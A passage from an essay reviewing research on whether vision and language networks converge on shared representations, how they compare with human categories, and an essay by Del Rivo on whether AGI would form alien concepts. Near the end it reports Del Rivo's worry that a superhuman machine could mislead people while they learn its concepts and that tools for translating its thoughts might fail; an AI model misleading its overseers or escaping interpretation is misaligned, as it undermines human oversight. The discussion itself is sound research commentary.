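With millions of items to choose from, the vision network may find a car in the same pose, while the language network finds a caption about the same model of car. Agreement between two vision networks, or two language networks, stayed stable as the collection grew, so size alone doesn't explain the drop in agreement between vision and language networks. That agreement did not drop when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1 per cent of the total. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the networks share broad categories but arrange items differently within them. They also found that, among recent language networks, stronger ones no longer agreed more with vision networks.

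Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a separate problem. Larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance, because they use longer lists of numbers and have more layers from which researchers can pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs so that images no longer went with their own captions, and recorded t, the score that shuffled pairs exceed only 5 per cent of the time. The corrected score is:

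corrected score = (observed score − t) / (1 − t)

A negative result counts as zero. If t is 0.3, a score of 0.4 becomes only 0.14 after the correction. The correction lowered the correlation between a language network's ability and its similarity to vision networks from 0.86 to 0.45 with CKA, a common measure of overall arrangement. With a measure based on nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks converge on which things are close to which, but not on how far apart they are. But they used the same 1,024 pairs as Huh, so Koepke's team thinks the remaining agreement is also about broad categories.

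Some similarity between networks has nothing to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language networks became less alike with training, falling from 0.864 to 0.612 on CKA, a measure of how similar their internal representations are. The paper attributes much of their similarity to shared design, and finds that they agree more in how they process a question than in how they reach an answer. Gröger and colleagues found CKA unreliable without correction, so the exact numbers may be misleading. Even if training does make the networks less alike, they may still have learned many of the same facts.

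Other researchers read the evidence as more favourable to convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the case for it overwhelming, but accepts that there is no agreement on what networks are converging towards. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that the training procedure and objective determine which similarity tests separately trained networks reliably pass, much as the game with 36 squares would suggest.

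These experiments provide only limited evidence about a brain-like AGI. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly tested the hypothesis on models that predict the effects of actions, as a brain-like AGI's world-model would. People also took the photographs and wrote the captions, so networks that learn from them could agree because of the world's structure or because of what people chose to photograph and mention. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

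### Comparing networks with people

If networks and people are both approaching the same model of reality, networks should also come to resemble people. In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues tested this for everyday objects. They showed AI models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out, collecting 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects. They could summarize the answers with 66 dimensions, many of which were easy to interpret. The objects fell into groups similar to those that people form, and the dimensions helped predict activity in parts of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and places.

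Chen Shani and colleagues, also in 2025, compared language models with classic experiments on how people sort things into categories. The models' broad categories matched people's fairly well, but they were worse at capturing finer differences, such as people's sense that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues think language models compress information more heavily than people, who keep detail that is useful in different situations.

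The two studies are compatible, and both fit Koepke's finding that networks agree on broad categories more than on detail. But the models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so their agreement with people is weak evidence about what a machine would learn by exploring the world for itself.

### Dogs, particles and pawns

An essay by Del Rivo, *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, helps to show where the two sides disagree. It divides concepts by what they are for:

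| Kind of concept | Example | Del Rivo's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Dog, chair, round | Likely to stay shared |
| Theoretical or mathematical | The concepts of fundamental physics | Likely to become alien |
| Specialized | A pawn in chess | Likely to multiply in areas people haven't thought about |

Del Rivo claims that a machine that can already pick out dogs reliably has little to gain from doing it in a stranger way, because the features people use may be about the best there are. Del Rivo doesn't claim that every machine will form the concept of a dog. The measurements mostly support the claim for broad categories, but they also suggest that a machine could agree with people about which things are cars and still disagree about which cars are similar.

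Theoretical concepts have changed much more than everyday ones. People today have very different ideas of matter from the ancient Greeks, but roughly the same idea of a dog. Del Rivo expects a machine that surpassed human ability to keep replacing theoretical concepts, since better ones would improve its predictions. The need to save computation would limit this to some extent. Nobody uses quantum mechanics to aim a cannon, and a machine would also have reason to use the theory that is easier to compute when it is accurate enough. But a new concept can also make a hard problem easy, and using it would then save effort.

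People invent specialized concepts for a purpose. The concept of a pawn, for example, would be useless to anyone who didn't play chess. A machine with its own tasks would presumably invent many more specialized concepts, and the grandmaster study suggests that people can learn at least some such concepts from well-chosen examples.

Del Rivo likens the task of explaining a machine's physics to that of a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with a bag of electronics. The physicist would have a very hard time, but mainly because the listeners would need to learn so much first. Del Rivo's more practical worries are that a machine could mislead people more easily while they were still learning its concepts, and that tools for translating its thoughts might suddenly stop working when it formed new concepts.

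Reflective concepts such as "easy to understand" don't fit neatly into any of Del Rivo's groups. Human flourishing is especially hard to place. Machines would probably learn to recognize its perceptual signs, such as health and laughter. But flourishing also depends on what people would accept as a good life, so a machine could predict the physical world perfectly and still need to learn about people to recognize flourishing correctly.
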